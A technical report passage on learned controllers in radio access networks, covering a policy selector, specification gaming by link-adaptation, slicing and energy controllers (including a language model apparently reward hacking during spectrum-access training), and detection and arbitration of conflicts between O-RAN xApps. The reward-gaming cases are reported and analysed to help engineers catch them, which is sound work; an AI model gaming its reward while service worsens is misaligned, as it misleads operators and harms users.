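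Before each control period, a selector chooses one policy for the whole network based on the operator's current objective, recent KPIs, the state of the network and a traffic forecast. The selector is a *contextual bandit*, which learns to predict the immediate score of each option in a given situation. It needs less data than full reinforcement learning because it does not model how a choice affects later periods.

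If the outcome satisfies every hard limit, its score is

0.75·P + 0.25·Q − 0.05·d, restricted to the range from 0 to 1,

where P measures success on the operator's main objective, Q combines other KPIs, and d is 1 if the selector has just changed policy and 0 otherwise. If the outcome breaks a limit, the score is

−1 + 0.9·f,

where f is the share of limits satisfied. This score is always negative, so no energy saving can compensate for a breach.

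A selector based on decision trees achieved an average score of 0.751, against 0.720 for always using the shortest path, the best single policy. It accepted an average of 97.1% of requests, against 95.3%. Switching by fixed rules scored 0.705 and a selector based on a linear model scored 0.685, both worse than always using the shortest path. The hard limits are needed because of policies like the lowest-energy one, which used 13% less energy than the shortest-path policy but accepted only 86% of requests.

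To compare the four policies fairly, Racedo and colleagues ran them all from identical starting conditions. In a live network, operators can see only the result of the policy they used. The evaluation also covered one period at a time, so it did not penalize choices that left the network in a poor state for the next period. The team has yet to test the selector in continuous operation or let it choose different policies for different services.

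A selector can switch only between its existing policies' behaviours, whereas Ericsson's controller can move gradually between caution and speed. But engineers can test four fixed policies individually before deployment and add a fifth without retraining the others, although the selector would have to learn when to use it. To add an objective to a multi-objective controller, they must retrain it. Ericsson's two rewards measure delivered data and radio resources but not electricity, so operators cannot use ω to instruct the controller to save energy overnight.

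## When a controller earns its reward and misses the goal

When ω is set to 1 in simulations of Ericsson's adjustable controller, about 60% of transmissions fail, and users get less data than they would at a lower setting. An operator who wants as much data as possible might reasonably choose 1, because it puts all the weight on delivered data. The training has worked, because the controller does maximise its reward, but that reward isn't throughput.

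### What counts as specification gaming

Researchers call this failure specification gaming or reward hacking. Let P(π) be the score that a policy π earns on the reward as written, which is a proxy for what the operator wants, and let T(π) measure how well the policy serves the operator's actual purpose. A controller games its specification when training moves it from a policy π to another policy π′ for which

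P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

If service gets worse and the reward is also low, poor training is the more likely cause, as with one of the xApps in *PandORA*. If the reward itself is flawed, better training can make service worse.

A loss that the operator accepts is a trade-off. The link adaptation controller that You and colleagues tested had more block errors than OLLA but delivered much more data. T went up for an operator who wants throughput and can tolerate some extra retransmissions. An operator who needs the BLER to stay at 10% would judge the same result differently, so identifying gaming requires knowing what the operator wanted as well as what was measured.

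A reward can also be wrong because a measurement is false. In the same team's base station, a block goes out 4 milliseconds after the controller picks its MCS, and the ACK or NACK takes another 8 milliseconds to come back. The controller may have made a dozen more choices by then, so the software has to match each reply to the right decision. If it matched each reply to the latest decision, the controller would learn from rewards for other choices. Engineers would need to fix the matching but could keep the reward's definition unchanged.

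In many applications of AI, nobody can measure the goal directly. Radio engineers often can, because they can record throughput and delay, although these measurements may arrive too late to use as the reward for decisions made every millisecond. Engineers can therefore catch many cases of gaming by checking a KPI that the reward leaves out.

### How retransmissions create a loophole

Because retransmission eventually delivers most blocks, a reward that ignores the failed attempts favours packing data too densely.

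Suppose a cautious policy packs 3 units of data into each unit of radio resource and always succeeds on the first attempt. An aggressive policy packs 5 units into each and always needs two attempts. The table compares their scores for one packet under three rewards.

| What the reward counts | Cautious | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal rate, once the packet arrives | 3 | 5 |
| Data per unit of radio resource, over all attempts | 3 | 2.5 |
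| The same, minus Ericsson's penalty for the failure | 3 | 2.5 − α |

The nominal-rate reward favours the aggressive policy, although that policy delivers a sixth less data from the same radio resources. The other two rewards rank the policies correctly.

Ericsson's *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* uses the third reward, which subtracts α times the attempt number for each failure. The reward's designers anticipated that a controller rewarded only for spectral efficiency might retransmit too much. To see the effect of the penalty, they trained three controllers that differed only in α and tested them in five simulated scenarios.

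With α = 0, the controller achieved the highest spectral efficiency in every scenario, but its BLER was in double digits and its throughput suffered. For users travelling at 100 to 200 km/h, its spectral efficiency was about 40% above OLLA's. With α = 2, this gain shrank to about 15% and the BLER fell to a few percent, but the controller was so conservative that throughput suffered again. The middle value, 0.5, generally gave the best throughput. Only three values were tested, so the optimum could be some distance from 0.5.

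For an operator who wants throughput, the controller with α = 0 is an example of specification gaming observed in a simulator. It scored higher than the other controllers on the reward it was trained on but delivered less throughput. The designers caused this failure deliberately by removing the penalty, so it shows that the loophole exists but not how often engineers overlook it.

Even with α = 0, the reward counts the radio resources used in every attempt, so the result needs another explanation. Ericsson's is that throughput also depends on time. A policy that sends 7 units and needs two attempts delivers 3.5 units per unit of resource, compared with 3 for the cautious policy. But if each attempt takes 1 millisecond and the failure report takes 8, the packet needs 10 milliseconds instead of 1. The base station can send other packets while it waits, so the real loss is much smaller than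 tenfold, but when traffic comes in short bursts it may have nothing else to send.

The formula may add to the problem because it gives every packet equal weight, however many resources the packet used. Suppose an aggressive policy sends 5 units of data in each packet, and half the packets arrive at the first attempt and half at the second. They score 5 and 2.5, and the average of 3.75 beats a policy that always delivers 3.5 units at the first attempt. But one packet of each kind carries 10 units of data over three units of resource, which is only 3.33 per unit. In this example, the penalty corrects the ranking once α exceeds 0.5.

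The reward has another gap in how it treats packets that never arrive. It counts radio resources only when a packet succeeds, so with α = 0 a packet that fails all five permitted attempts brings no penalty beyond the missed reward. With α = 0.5, the same packet brings a penalty of 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 7.5. Both gaps follow from the formula, but Ericsson's results do not show how much either contributed.

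### The repair on real equipment

You and colleagues anticipated the same loophole, so they divide the reward for the laboratory radios by the attempt number and penalise failures. Their base station normally reuses the MCS, so each attempt needs about the same resources, and dividing by the attempt number works as well as counting the resources used. Ericsson's controller can choose a new MCS for each retransmission, so its reward has to count the resources each attempt used.

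In the illustrative example, ignoring the discount factor, the laboratory reward is 3 for the cautious policy and 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 for the aggressive one. The penalty's effect depends on the unit for block size. If the reward counts bits, delivering a 10,000-bit block at the first attempt adds 10,000 times as much as a first failure subtracts, so the reward discourages failed attempts almost entirely through the division by the number of attempts.

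The team did not test a version without the repair, so its experiment can't show how much the repair helped. The repair guards against a failure that Ericsson has observed in simulation and that is anticipated, but not yet observed, on real equipment.

The laboratory results also show that a high BLER is not enough to diagnose gaming. BayesLA, a statistical method that estimates how likely each MCS is to succeed, had the highest BLER of the three systems when the phone was moving, at 0.23. It still delivered roughly a fifth more data than OLLA, which had the lowest BLER.

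### What happens across Ericsson's preference range

Demirel and colleagues ran 480 simulations of the adjustable controller at each of many values of ω, which weighs delivered data against the radio resources used. The loophole appeared gradually as ω changed.

| ω | Result |
|---|---|
| Near 0 | BLER near 0%, small packets, low throughput |
| About 0.34 | Highest throughput |
| About 0.5 | Highest spectral efficiency |
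| Near 1 | BLER near 60%, throughput and spectral efficiency both below their best |

At ω = 1, the resource cost disappears and the reward for a packet is its full size, whether it arrives at the first attempt or the fifth. This is the nominal-rate reward from the earlier example. For other values of ω, with one unit of cost per attempt, the example's cautious policy scores 3ω − (1 − ω) and its aggressive policy scores 5ω − 2(1 − ω). The aggressive policy scores higher when ω exceeds one third. This threshold is close to 0.34 only by a coincidence of the example's numbers.

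Between 0.34 and 0.5, the controller trades some throughput for better use of the spectrum, and an operator might want either. Above 0.5, again in simulation, throughput and spectrum use both get worse while the packets keep getting larger. Operators have no use for large packets as such, so the controller is gaming its reward here under any sensible goal. At the other extreme, a controller rewarded only for sparing radio resources also fails, because it sends small, safe packets and wastes much of what a good channel could carry.

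An operator who set ω by hand would therefore need to measure throughput, as Ericsson's optimizer does.

### Queues, averages and energy

**Queue length instead of delay.** Several of the slicing xApps described earlier learn to keep queues short because their designers want low delay. Tsampazi's dissertation (2026), *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, which includes the *PandORA* work, explains that the experiments use queue length in place of latency because srsRAN, the open-source base-station software they run on, does not measure latency directly.

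The two quantities are related by Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory:

average wait = average queue / average arrival rate.

In one of Tsampazi's emulator tests, the delay-sensitive slice had a tenth of the bandwidth and a median queue of 688. If the unit is bytes, as in *PandORA*, and the average queue was similar, traffic arriving at 89.3 kilobits per second would wait about 62 milliseconds. At a tenth of that rate, the same queue would mean a wait of about 0.6 seconds. A reward based on queue length would be the same in both cases.

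A queue also gets shorter when old packets expire unsent, or when an app responds to poor service by sending less. A controller rewarded for short queues could learn to exploit either effect. This failure is hypothetical, but a test that also measures queue length instead of delay could not reveal it.

**Totals that hide weak users.** *Dynamic SDN-based Radio Access Network Slicing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rewards its slicing controller with the sum of all users' data rates, across every base station and both urgent and broadband traffic. A resource block usually carries more data to a phone near the base station than to one at the edge of the cell. Unless a separate limit protects the edge user, a controller can therefore raise the total by giving that user too few blocks, though this case is hypothetical too.

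*When Multiple Agents Learn to Schedule* (2019) mentions the product of users' rates as an alternative to the sum, and notes that the choice of reward significantly affects performance. Rates of 9 and 1 Mbps have a larger sum than two rates of 4.5 Mbps but a smaller product (9 instead of 20.25), so the product favours the more even outcome.

If the product of users' data rates includes only connected users, the controller can sometimes raise it by disconnecting a slow user. Three users at 4, 4 and 0.5 Mbps have a product of 8, and disconnecting the slowest raises it to 16. If the rates are in kilobits per second, the same disconnection divides the product by 500. Whether the controller gains by dropping a user can therefore depend on the unit an engineer chose.

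The closest observed case comes from the simulation by Martínez and colleagues, in which the lighter broadband service fell far short of its expected speed, probably because of the reward's weights.

A controller rewarded for energy efficiency, measured in bits per joule, can increase its reward by shrinking coverage and serving fewer people. Suppose a cell delivers 100 gigabits using 10 megajoules, and the controller reduces its coverage so that it delivers 90 gigabits using 6 megajoules. Efficiency rises from 10 to 15 gigabits per megajoule, but the people who would have received the other 10 gigabits have no service.

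Designers have anticipated the general problem. *Wireless large AI model* (2025), a survey, describes an energy-efficiency reward for trajectory planning that subtracts a constant penalty when the data rate in a time slot falls below a required average. The penalty discourages the controller from saving energy by not delivering data. In a cell-sleep controller, the same penalty would protect coverage poorly, because an average can stay high while some phones have no signal. It would also do nothing to limit the severity of a breach, because the penalty is the same for small and large breaches.

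Documented cases of a learned controller saving energy while worsening coverage are hard to find. Bimo and colleagues simulated power cuts but did not report coverage, so their results cannot show whether it worsened.

### A result its authors call reward hacking

In *LLM-Driven Large-Scale Spectrum Access*, Yang, Gao and Zhang (2026) trained a language model to assign radio channels to users in a simulated cell. The reward scored whether the answer was valid, how much its throughput exceeded that of a random assignment, and whether the answer was long enough. When they doubled the weight on throughput, training levelled off at 17,762, which they suggest was due to reward hacking.

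They give no unit for this figure. If it is throughput in their 1,000-user network, it is worse than the 20,713 that random assignment achieved there. But training may simply have gone badly. A low plateau would show gaming only if the reward also rose while performance fell.

The length requirement is a more plausible loophole. To encourage careful reasoning, the team penalises answers shorter than 512 tokens (word fragments), but a model could avoid the penalty by padding a careless answer. That failure is hypothetical, whereas removing the requirement caused training to collapse and produce no valid assignments.

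### Why a better controller can give worse service

A flawed reward may do little harm until a controller becomes good at maximising it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this outside telecoms, using four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards. They varied the size of the model, how finely it could adjust its actions, and how noisy its observations were. More capable controllers typically earned more of the written reward and less of the true reward. In some cases, behaviour shifted and true performance dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

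Radio engineers make similar upgrades when they install a larger neural network, allow finer power settings or supply cleaner measurements. Each upgrade could let the new controller exploit a flaw in the reward that the previous one was too limited to exploit. It is uncertain how often this would happen in a RAN, because the study by Pan and colleagues did not cover radio control.

If an xApp has not found the best policy for its own reward, as seems to have happened in *PandORA*, its good behaviour in early tests is weak evidence that the reward is sound. Engineers should therefore recheck KPIs outside the reward after every upgrade, even if the reward hasn't changed. If behaviour can shift abruptly between versions, a steady record from earlier ones is limited reassurance.

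### The missing record from live networks

All the observed cases above come from simulators. The experiment by You and colleagues used real radios, but in a laboratory and with the retransmission loophole already closed. Published accounts of a learned controller gaming its reward on a commercial network are hard to find, which can be interpreted in two ways.

Such failures may be rare. Most of the controllers described so far have run only in simulators or on testbeds, so they have had little opportunity to fail while serving customers. Engineers also understand some of the loopholes well. Ericsson and You's team both identified the retransmission problem in advance and changed their rewards to prevent it. If a controller caused 60% of blocks to fail, operators monitoring it would probably notice and turn it off within a day.

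The failures may also go unreported. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, including several that exploited flawed rewards. Sixteen were newly documented. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers usually share such stories informally and seldom write them up. They did not focus on telecoms and chose cases they found interesting, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

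Telecoms companies have other reasons not to report such failures. Vendors may treat their reward functions as trade secrets, and an engineer who finds a loophole during testing can fix it without publishing anything. A customer with a slow connection cannot tell whether a controller's reward is responsible.

Both explanations are probably partly true, but the lack of reports is weak evidence that live controllers avoid the problem. Engineers are most likely to notice dramatic failures, such as a very high BLER. A few starved users at the edge of a cell could go unnoticed for months while the average looks good. Operators could make the record more informative by publishing some KPIs that each learned controller's reward leaves out, measured before and after deployment.

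## How controllers come into conflict and how conflicts are detected

Even controllers with sound rewards can defeat an operator's goal when several run at once. Suppose an energy xApp saves 300 watts by putting cell 12 to sleep at night. A coverage xApp from another vendor then detects weak signals in the area that cell 12 served and raises the transmit power of three neighbouring cells, each of which draws 120 watts more. Both xApps have met their objectives, since cell 12 uses less electricity and the phones have a good signal again, but the network uses 60 watts more than before.

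Testing either xApp alone would not expose this hypothetical failure, and in O-RAN the two vendors may never have seen each other's code. *XAI4C* (Varshney, Puligheddu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier simulation study in which a load-balancing xApp and a handover xApp ran without coordination. Phones bounced between cells, which caused many handover failures.

### Direct, indirect and implicit conflicts

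O-RAN distinguishes three types of conflict between xApps. *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2024) defines them using two kinds of set. I(A) contains the parameters xApp A can change, and P(k) contains the parameters known to affect KPI k.

In a *direct conflict*, two xApps set the same parameter, so

I(A) ∩ I(B) ≠ ∅.

This condition shows only that a conflict is possible, because the xApps may request the same value. In a simulation by Wadud and colleagues, an energy xApp sets a cell's transmit power to 3 dBm (2 milliwatts), and a handover xApp then requests 50 dBm (100 watts). If nothing intervenes, the cell uses whichever value arrived last.

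In an *indirect conflict*, the xApps set different parameters that affect the same KPI. A load-balancing xApp may change a cell's coverage area by tilting its antenna. A handover xApp may change the cell's individual offset, a bias in decibels that phones apply when comparing cells. Both changes move the boundary at which phones switch cells, so their combined effect can be bad even if each change is reasonable on its own.

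In an *implicit conflict*, one xApp's action degrades another's KPI through an effect that nobody modelled, so the parameter responsible is missing from P(k). For example, one xApp may protect service quality for a group of users while another tries to minimise handovers. If the protected users take up most of a cell's capacity, other phones may move to neighbouring cells, and handovers increase.

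Once engineers discover such a path, they can add the parameter to P(k), and the conflict becomes indirect. The two types therefore differ in what engineers know about the network, and their radio effects may be identical.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Wadud and colleagues say that some studies, including the one that introduced the PACIFISTA framework, use "implicit" for what O-RAN calls indirect, and "indirect" for cases where one parameter affects another. They argue that this makes the studies' detection methods flawed, which seems too strong, since a method that finds a link between a parameter and a KPI is useful whatever the link is called. But an operator buying a tool that detects "implicit conflicts" should check whether it can find unknown links or only known ones.

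### Horizontal and vertical conflicts

The examples so far are *horizontal* conflicts, which arise between controllers at the same level. The two xApps usually run on the same near-real-time RIC but can also run on neighbouring RICs, for instance when each controls one side of a cell boundary.

*Vertical* conflicts arise between levels. An rApp may send an A1 policy to minimise energy use while an xApp keeps extra capacity active to reduce delay. According to Varshney and colleagues, this can happen because the xApp misinterprets or ignores the policy, or because the two goals contradict each other. Correcting the xApp's software would help only in the first case.

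Some conflicts are visible in the goals themselves. The 3GPP draft *Rel 19 pCR TR28.867 Revise terminology on CCL conflicts* describes two control loops, one that must keep the load on a piece of equipment above 90% to use it fully and another that must keep it below 90% to avoid congestion. No load level satisfies both, so software could detect the conflict by comparing the targets before either loop acts.

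### What each method can find

Most conflicts are harder to spot than that, and the available methods differ in which types they can find and how early.

| Method | Direct | Indirect | Implicit | When it can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing requests | Yes | No | No | Before an action |
| Conflict graph | Yes | If the graph contains the link | No | Before deployment |
| Sandbox profiling | Yes | Yes | If the tests trigger it | Before deployment |
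| Inference from logs | Yes | Yes | If the logs contain its effects | After harm, or earlier with simulated logs |
| Feature attribution after a KPI drop | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | After harm |

### Comparing requests before an action

The simplest method is to check whether two xApps want different values for the same parameter. O-RAN SC's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023), a set of slides from the community that writes open-source O-RAN software, describes how a conflict manager on the near-real-time RIC does this:

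1. Before sending a command, an xApp sends the manager a guidance request that identifies the phone and the parameters it plans to change.
2. The manager checks its records of recent requests and commands for the same phone and parameters.
3. If it finds no conflict, it tells the xApp to proceed, updates its records and starts a timer. If it finds one, the xApp discards the command.
4. When the timer expires, the manager clears the record.

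The operator can configure the timer's length. If two xApps move a phone back and forth every 20 seconds, a 10-second timer expires before each new request, so the manager detects no conflict. A timer of several minutes would detect the pattern but could also block a useful correction after conditions change.

Requesting guidance is optional for xApps. If an xApp skips the request, its command goes straight to the base station, and the manager only receives a copy for its records. The next xApp that does request guidance may then have to give way, so the design favours xApps that never request it.

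The main field in the reply format is called "isRequestConflicting", but the slides define "true" to mean that the command will *not* cause a conflict. A developer who relied on the name would build an xApp that discards harmless commands and sends conflicting ones.

Guidance requests in the 2023 version covered only individual phones, with cells and slices planned for later. That version would therefore have missed the clash over a cell's transmit power in the simulation by Wadud and colleagues. The developers also left indirect conflicts for a future version, because finding them requires knowing which parameters influence each other's results.

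### Conflict graphs

A conflict graph links each xApp to the parameters it sets and each parameter to the KPIs it affects. Two xApps may conflict directly if they set the same parameter, and indirectly if their parameters affect the same KPI. In the overnight example, the graph links both xApps to energy use, the energy xApp through cell 12's sleep state and the coverage xApp through transmit power. An operator who checked the graph before installing the coverage xApp would be warned of a possible indirect conflict.

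The warning depends on the graph containing both links. Wadud and colleagues propose that the operator enter each xApp's parameters and KPIs when installing it, and that an algorithm then build the graph. As printed, the algorithm links a parameter only to the KPIs of xApps that set it. The coverage xApp's vendor would probably list signal strength as its KPI but not energy use, so the graph would lack the link between that xApp's parameter and energy use.

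The same gap appears in the paper's example of an indirect conflict, where a parameter set by two xApps affects the KPIs of a third. The published algorithm could not find that link from the declarations alone, so it has to come from measurements or an engineer's knowledge of radio.

A basic graph can also give false warnings, because it shows only that two xApps could interfere. For example, both may push throughput in the same direction, or one may have a negligible effect on it.

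Wadud and colleagues also use the graph while the network is running. When an important KPI falls below its threshold, their software looks for a parameter that changed at that moment and applies these rules in order:

1. If the xApp responsible for the KPI made the change itself, there is no conflict.
2. If another xApp made the change and both xApps can set the parameter, the conflict is direct.
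3. If the parameter is in the KPI's known group, P(k), the conflict is indirect.
4. Otherwise, the conflict is implicit.

On a model with five made-up xApps, this took an average of 0.4 to 0.5 milliseconds and classified every case correctly. The speed is useful, but the perfect score is weak evidence of accuracy on real networks. The rules and the correct answers came from the same graph, so the test mainly confirmed that the software applies its rules properly.

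The fourth rule is the weakest because it treats events that coincide as cause and effect. If the end of a football match pushes a KPI past its threshold just as an xApp changes an unrelated setting, the software reports an implicit conflict. The rule can also miss slow effects. If a parameter change fills a neighbouring cell over ten minutes, the KPI may cross its threshold when no parameter is changing.

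### Learning the links from logs

Software can estimate missing links between parameters and KPIs from recorded data. *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025) proposes collecting parameter values at the start of each interval and KPIs at the end, from a simulator or a digital twin. A model learns to predict each KPI from the parameters. A technique called SHAP then estimates how much each parameter contributed to the predictions, and parameters with large contributions are linked to that KPI.

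SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide credit among a model's inputs. Suppose the model predicts a throughput of 6 Mbps under normal settings, 4 Mbps if the cell has fewer resource blocks, 5 Mbps if it has a lower maximum MCS, and 2 Mbps if both change. Reducing the blocks lowers the prediction by 2 Mbps if that change comes first and by 3 Mbps if it comes second, so SHAP assigns it the average, −2.5 Mbps. The lower MCS limit gets −1.5 Mbps, and the two values add up to the full drop of 4 Mbps.

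These scores explain the model's prediction, which may rest on correlation and not on cause. The following made-up averages show how misleading this can be:

| Load | Speed at low power | Speed at high power | Share of the time at low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 Mbps | 10 Mbps | 90% |
| Heavy | 4 Mbps | 6 Mbps | 10% |

Reducing power lowers the speed by 1 Mbps under light load and 2 Mbps under heavy load. But if light and heavy periods are equally common, the logs show a higher average speed at low power (8.5 Mbps) than at high power (6.4 Mbps), because the energy xApp chose low power mostly when load was light. A model that omits load would wrongly predict that reducing power makes the network faster.

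The paper therefore uses SHAP only to suggest possible conflicts, then applies causal inference, which estimates the effect of deliberately changing a parameter. In the example, comparing periods with similar load is enough to estimate this effect. On a real network, phone movement, the weather and other xApps may also affect both the parameter and the result, and the logs may not record all of them.

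*Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) summarises two approaches that apply machine learning to the graph itself. One uses GraphSAGE, a type of neural network for graphs, to reconstruct hidden links between applications and the resources they influence. The other, GRAPHICA, predicts all three types of conflict and identifies the xApps that caused them, even when some types are rare in its training data. Such models can find patterns that no engineer entered by hand. However, they need correctly labelled examples, which for implicit conflicts will probably come from simulations, where the causes are known.

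### PACIFISTA: profiling applications in a sandbox

PACIFISTA, a 2024 framework, checks for conflicts before an application reaches a live network. It combines a conflict graph with measurements of how each application behaves.

Engineers first run each application in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and record its settings and the resulting KPIs. These records form a statistical profile of how often each value occurred under the test conditions. PACIFISTA then builds a hierarchical graph, with applications in one layer, parameters in the next and KPIs in the last. The graph shows which applications could interfere, and comparing their profiles indicates how severe the interference might be.

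One measure of severity is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) distance,

D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|,

where F₁(x) and F₂(x) are the shares of measurements at or below x in the two profiles. Suppose throughput is at or below 4 Mbps in 10% of measurements when a slicing xApp runs alone, and in 40% when an energy xApp is also active. If the gap is no larger at any other speed, D is 0.3. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

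The K-S distance, D, depends mainly on how many results change rather than on how much they change. If every measurement drops from exactly 5.0 to 4.9 Mbps, D is 1. If one measurement in ten drops from 5 Mbps to zero, D is only 0.1, although most operators would consider this far worse. An operator who sets a limit on D would also need to check how large the losses are and which users they affect.

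PACIFISTA's developers tested it on the Colosseum emulator and report that users could lose 16% of their throughput even when the xApps had similar goals. Conflicting goals could make the network unstable and reduce performance by up to 30%. The 16% loss means that an operator can't rule out a conflict by checking that two xApps have similar goals.

Profiling 20 applications separately takes 20 profiles, while testing every pair would take 190 experiments. But a learned controller reacts to the state of the network, which other controllers change. Its behaviour alongside another xApp may therefore differ from its profile, and some conflicts may appear only when three or more run together. Varshney and colleagues also point out that the predictions depend on the quality and detail of the sandbox data. For example, a profile recorded in light traffic may poorly predict how an application behaves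 at a stadium on match day.

### XAI4C: explaining a drop in service

XAI4C, the system developed by Varshney and colleagues, runs after a KPI has degraded. It is designed to determine whether the cause was conflicting xApps or something outside their control, such as worse radio conditions.

The system calculates SHAP scores for each active xApp's recent decisions. It then finds an earlier period with similar conditions, such as the number of users and the load, and calculates the SHAP distance for each input:

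distance = |score now − score then|.

If the resource-block limit contributed +1.0 to an xApp's output in the earlier period and −1.5 now, the distance is 2.5. A classifier trained in advance uses these distances to label the drop as a conflict or an external change. The inputs with the largest distances also indicate which parameter to correct.

This approach works without access to an xApp's code, which suits a platform with software from many vendors, but it needs a comparable earlier period without the conflict. That period may not exist if two xApps have interfered with each other since they were installed.

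Varshney and colleagues tested XAI4C in a simulation with three xApps. A learned slicing xApp divided resource blocks between a broadband slice and a slice for urgent traffic. An energy xApp limited how many blocks were available, and a third xApp capped the MCS according to the available processing power. Only the slicing xApp ran in the stable scenario, while all three ran in the conflict scenario. In the external scenario, the slicing xApp again ran alone, but the signal quality varied 20% more.

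XAI4C's detection accuracy was 61%, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common causes. The team reports that XAI4C was 30% more accurate than a method inspired by PACIFISTA. That method's accuracy was about 47% if the 30% is a relative improvement, or 31% if it means percentage points. Both figures are below 50%, so the comparison is a weak test. The comparison also used an adaptation of PACIFISTA's K-S distance to a running network, whereas PACIFISTA itself is mainly a tool for use before deployment.

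The test covered 200 one-millisecond intervals, or 0.2 seconds of network time. It had only one source of conflict and one external cause, and they never occurred together. On a live network, a conflict and a fading signal could easily coincide.

XAI4C needed 10 measurement intervals to detect a conflict, compared with 17 for the other method, which saved 7 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time to calculate the SHAP scores, which was 330 milliseconds for ten samples with ten inputs, far longer than the measurements took. The total still fits within the near-real-time RIC's one-second limit.

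The computing time for SHAP analysis grows with the network. The number of inputs is roughly the number of xApps times the number of KPIs, so 25 xApps and 20 KPIs would give 500. At that size, the general version of SHAP took more than 3 seconds for a neural network. A faster version showed almost no increase in time but works only with models based on decision trees. Running the analysis only after a KPI drops reduces the amount of computation, but some users experience bad service before the analysis begins.

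### What O-RAN specifies

O-RAN's architecture includes a conflict management function in the near-real-time RIC, but Varshney and colleagues note that the architecture leaves the implementation details to future standards. The O-RAN Alliance published its first technical report on the subject in 2024. According to the alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024), the report covers only conflicts between xApps that involve the E2 interface and recommends further work on binding specifications.

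The main binding document is the near-real-time RIC architecture specification. Version 8.00 came out in February 2026, and the O-RAN Alliance's *71 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since November 2025* (2026) lists improvements to the E2 guidance services among that version's changes. The July release notes list no newer version, though the O-RAN Alliance's *Statements and Announcements* records another 66 new or updated documents in October.

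Work on the slower controllers is at an earlier stage. The O-RAN Alliance's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) includes the first report on conflicts involving R1, the interface through which rApps use the non-real-time RIC, and the second version of a study on conflicts between A1 policies. The R1 report covers detection, arbitration and mitigation. Both documents analyse the problem and make recommendations, so they do not yet require vendors to build anything.

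E2 guidance gives xApps a standard way to request advice on a planned action, but the quality of the advice depends on the vendor's conflict manager. The vendor chooses the detection method and how long to keep earlier requests. Someone also has to specify which parameters affect which KPIs, and the operator has to decide which KPIs to protect. One vendor's manager might compare only requests for the same parameter, while another's might account for the fact that antenna tilt and handover offsets both move cell boundaries. The same two xApps could then receive a warning on one platform and be allowed to proceed on the other.

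## How conflicts between controllers are resolved

When a conflict manager finds two incompatible requests, it still has to send one setting to the base station. It selects that setting by a rule chosen in advance, and different rules can give different settings from the same facts.

### One choice of transmit power

Suppose a cell can transmit at 30, 34, 38 or 42 dBm (about 1, 2.5, 6.3 or 16 watts). An energy application and a throughput application each rate the four power levels from 0 to 1.

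| Power | Energy rating | Throughput rating | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 dBm | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.300 |
| 34 dBm | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.25 | 0.385 |
| 38 dBm | 0.5 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.325 |
| 42 dBm | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.10 | 0.100 |

Each of the four power settings is correct under some reasonable rule. Maximizing the sum of the energy and throughput scores gives 30 dBm, and maximizing their product gives 34 dBm. Giving throughput priority leads to 42 dBm. Requiring scores of at least 0.5 for energy and 0.6 for throughput leaves only 38 dBm.

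The arbitration rule also expresses the operator's objective. An operator could write a careful intent for each application but, by accepting the conflict manager's default rule, let the platform's supplier decide how much additional throughput justifies using an extra watt.

### Fixed priorities

The simplest rule is to rank the applications and grant the request of the higher-ranked one. *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023) presents a conflict manager that works this way, and several later systems build on it. In the paper's simulation, the manager significantly improved network performance but slightly reduced reliability.

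A ranking is easy to apply and explain, but it ignores how much each side gains or loses. In the power example, increasing power from 38 to 42 dBm raises the throughput rating by 0.35 and lowers the energy rating by 0.4. A ranking that puts throughput first would lead to the same increase even if the throughput rating rose by only 0.01. A1GENT's action merger has the same weakness.

Priority may not even serve the application that wins. Wadud and colleagues tested this on the clash in which an energy xApp requests 3 dBm and a handover xApp then requests 50 dBm. They simulated four base stations and 100 users for ten minutes, 500 times over, and compared five responses:

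- apply the latest request
- return to the default of 30 dBm
- always grant the energy xApp's request
- always grant the handover xApp's request
- use QACM, a method that looks for a power level at which both xApps meet their service thresholds, or come as close as possible

QACM delivered 90% to 100% more data per joule than either priority rule. Always granting the energy xApp's requests resulted in worse energy efficiency, even though that was the xApp's own KPI, because at the requested 3 dBm a cell uses very little power but also delivers little data. Compared with applying the latest request, QACM also reduced link failures by about 17% and handovers by 2.2%.

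The two requested power levels differ by a factor of 50,000 in watts, so a compromise had more room than usual to do better. Returning to 30 dBm caused the most link failures, even more than 3 dBm, which is hard to explain because a stronger signal should hold connections better.

### Bargaining over utilities

The largest-product rule comes from game theory, where it is called Nash bargaining. It penalises any option that leaves one side with almost nothing, which is why 42 dBm scores so badly in the example. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023), in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, applied it to conflicting xApps, along with a related rule, the Eisenberg-Gale solution. In its usual form, that rule picks the option that maximises

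w₁·log u₁ + w₂·log u₂ + …,

where each u is an application's utility (its rating of the option) and each w is its weight. With equal weights, this gives the same answer as the largest product. If throughput counts three times as much as energy, the choice in the example moves from 34 to 38 dBm, and at four times as much it moves to 42. The team showed that bargaining could balance conflicting parameters, but only on a theoretical example.

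The choice of rule depends on where the utilities come from. If vendors report them, the scales may not be comparable. For example, if the throughput vendor rates its options from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, every score doubles. Maximizing the sum then gives 42 dBm instead of 30 dBm. Maximizing the product still gives 34 dBm, because doubling one vendor's scores doubles every product.

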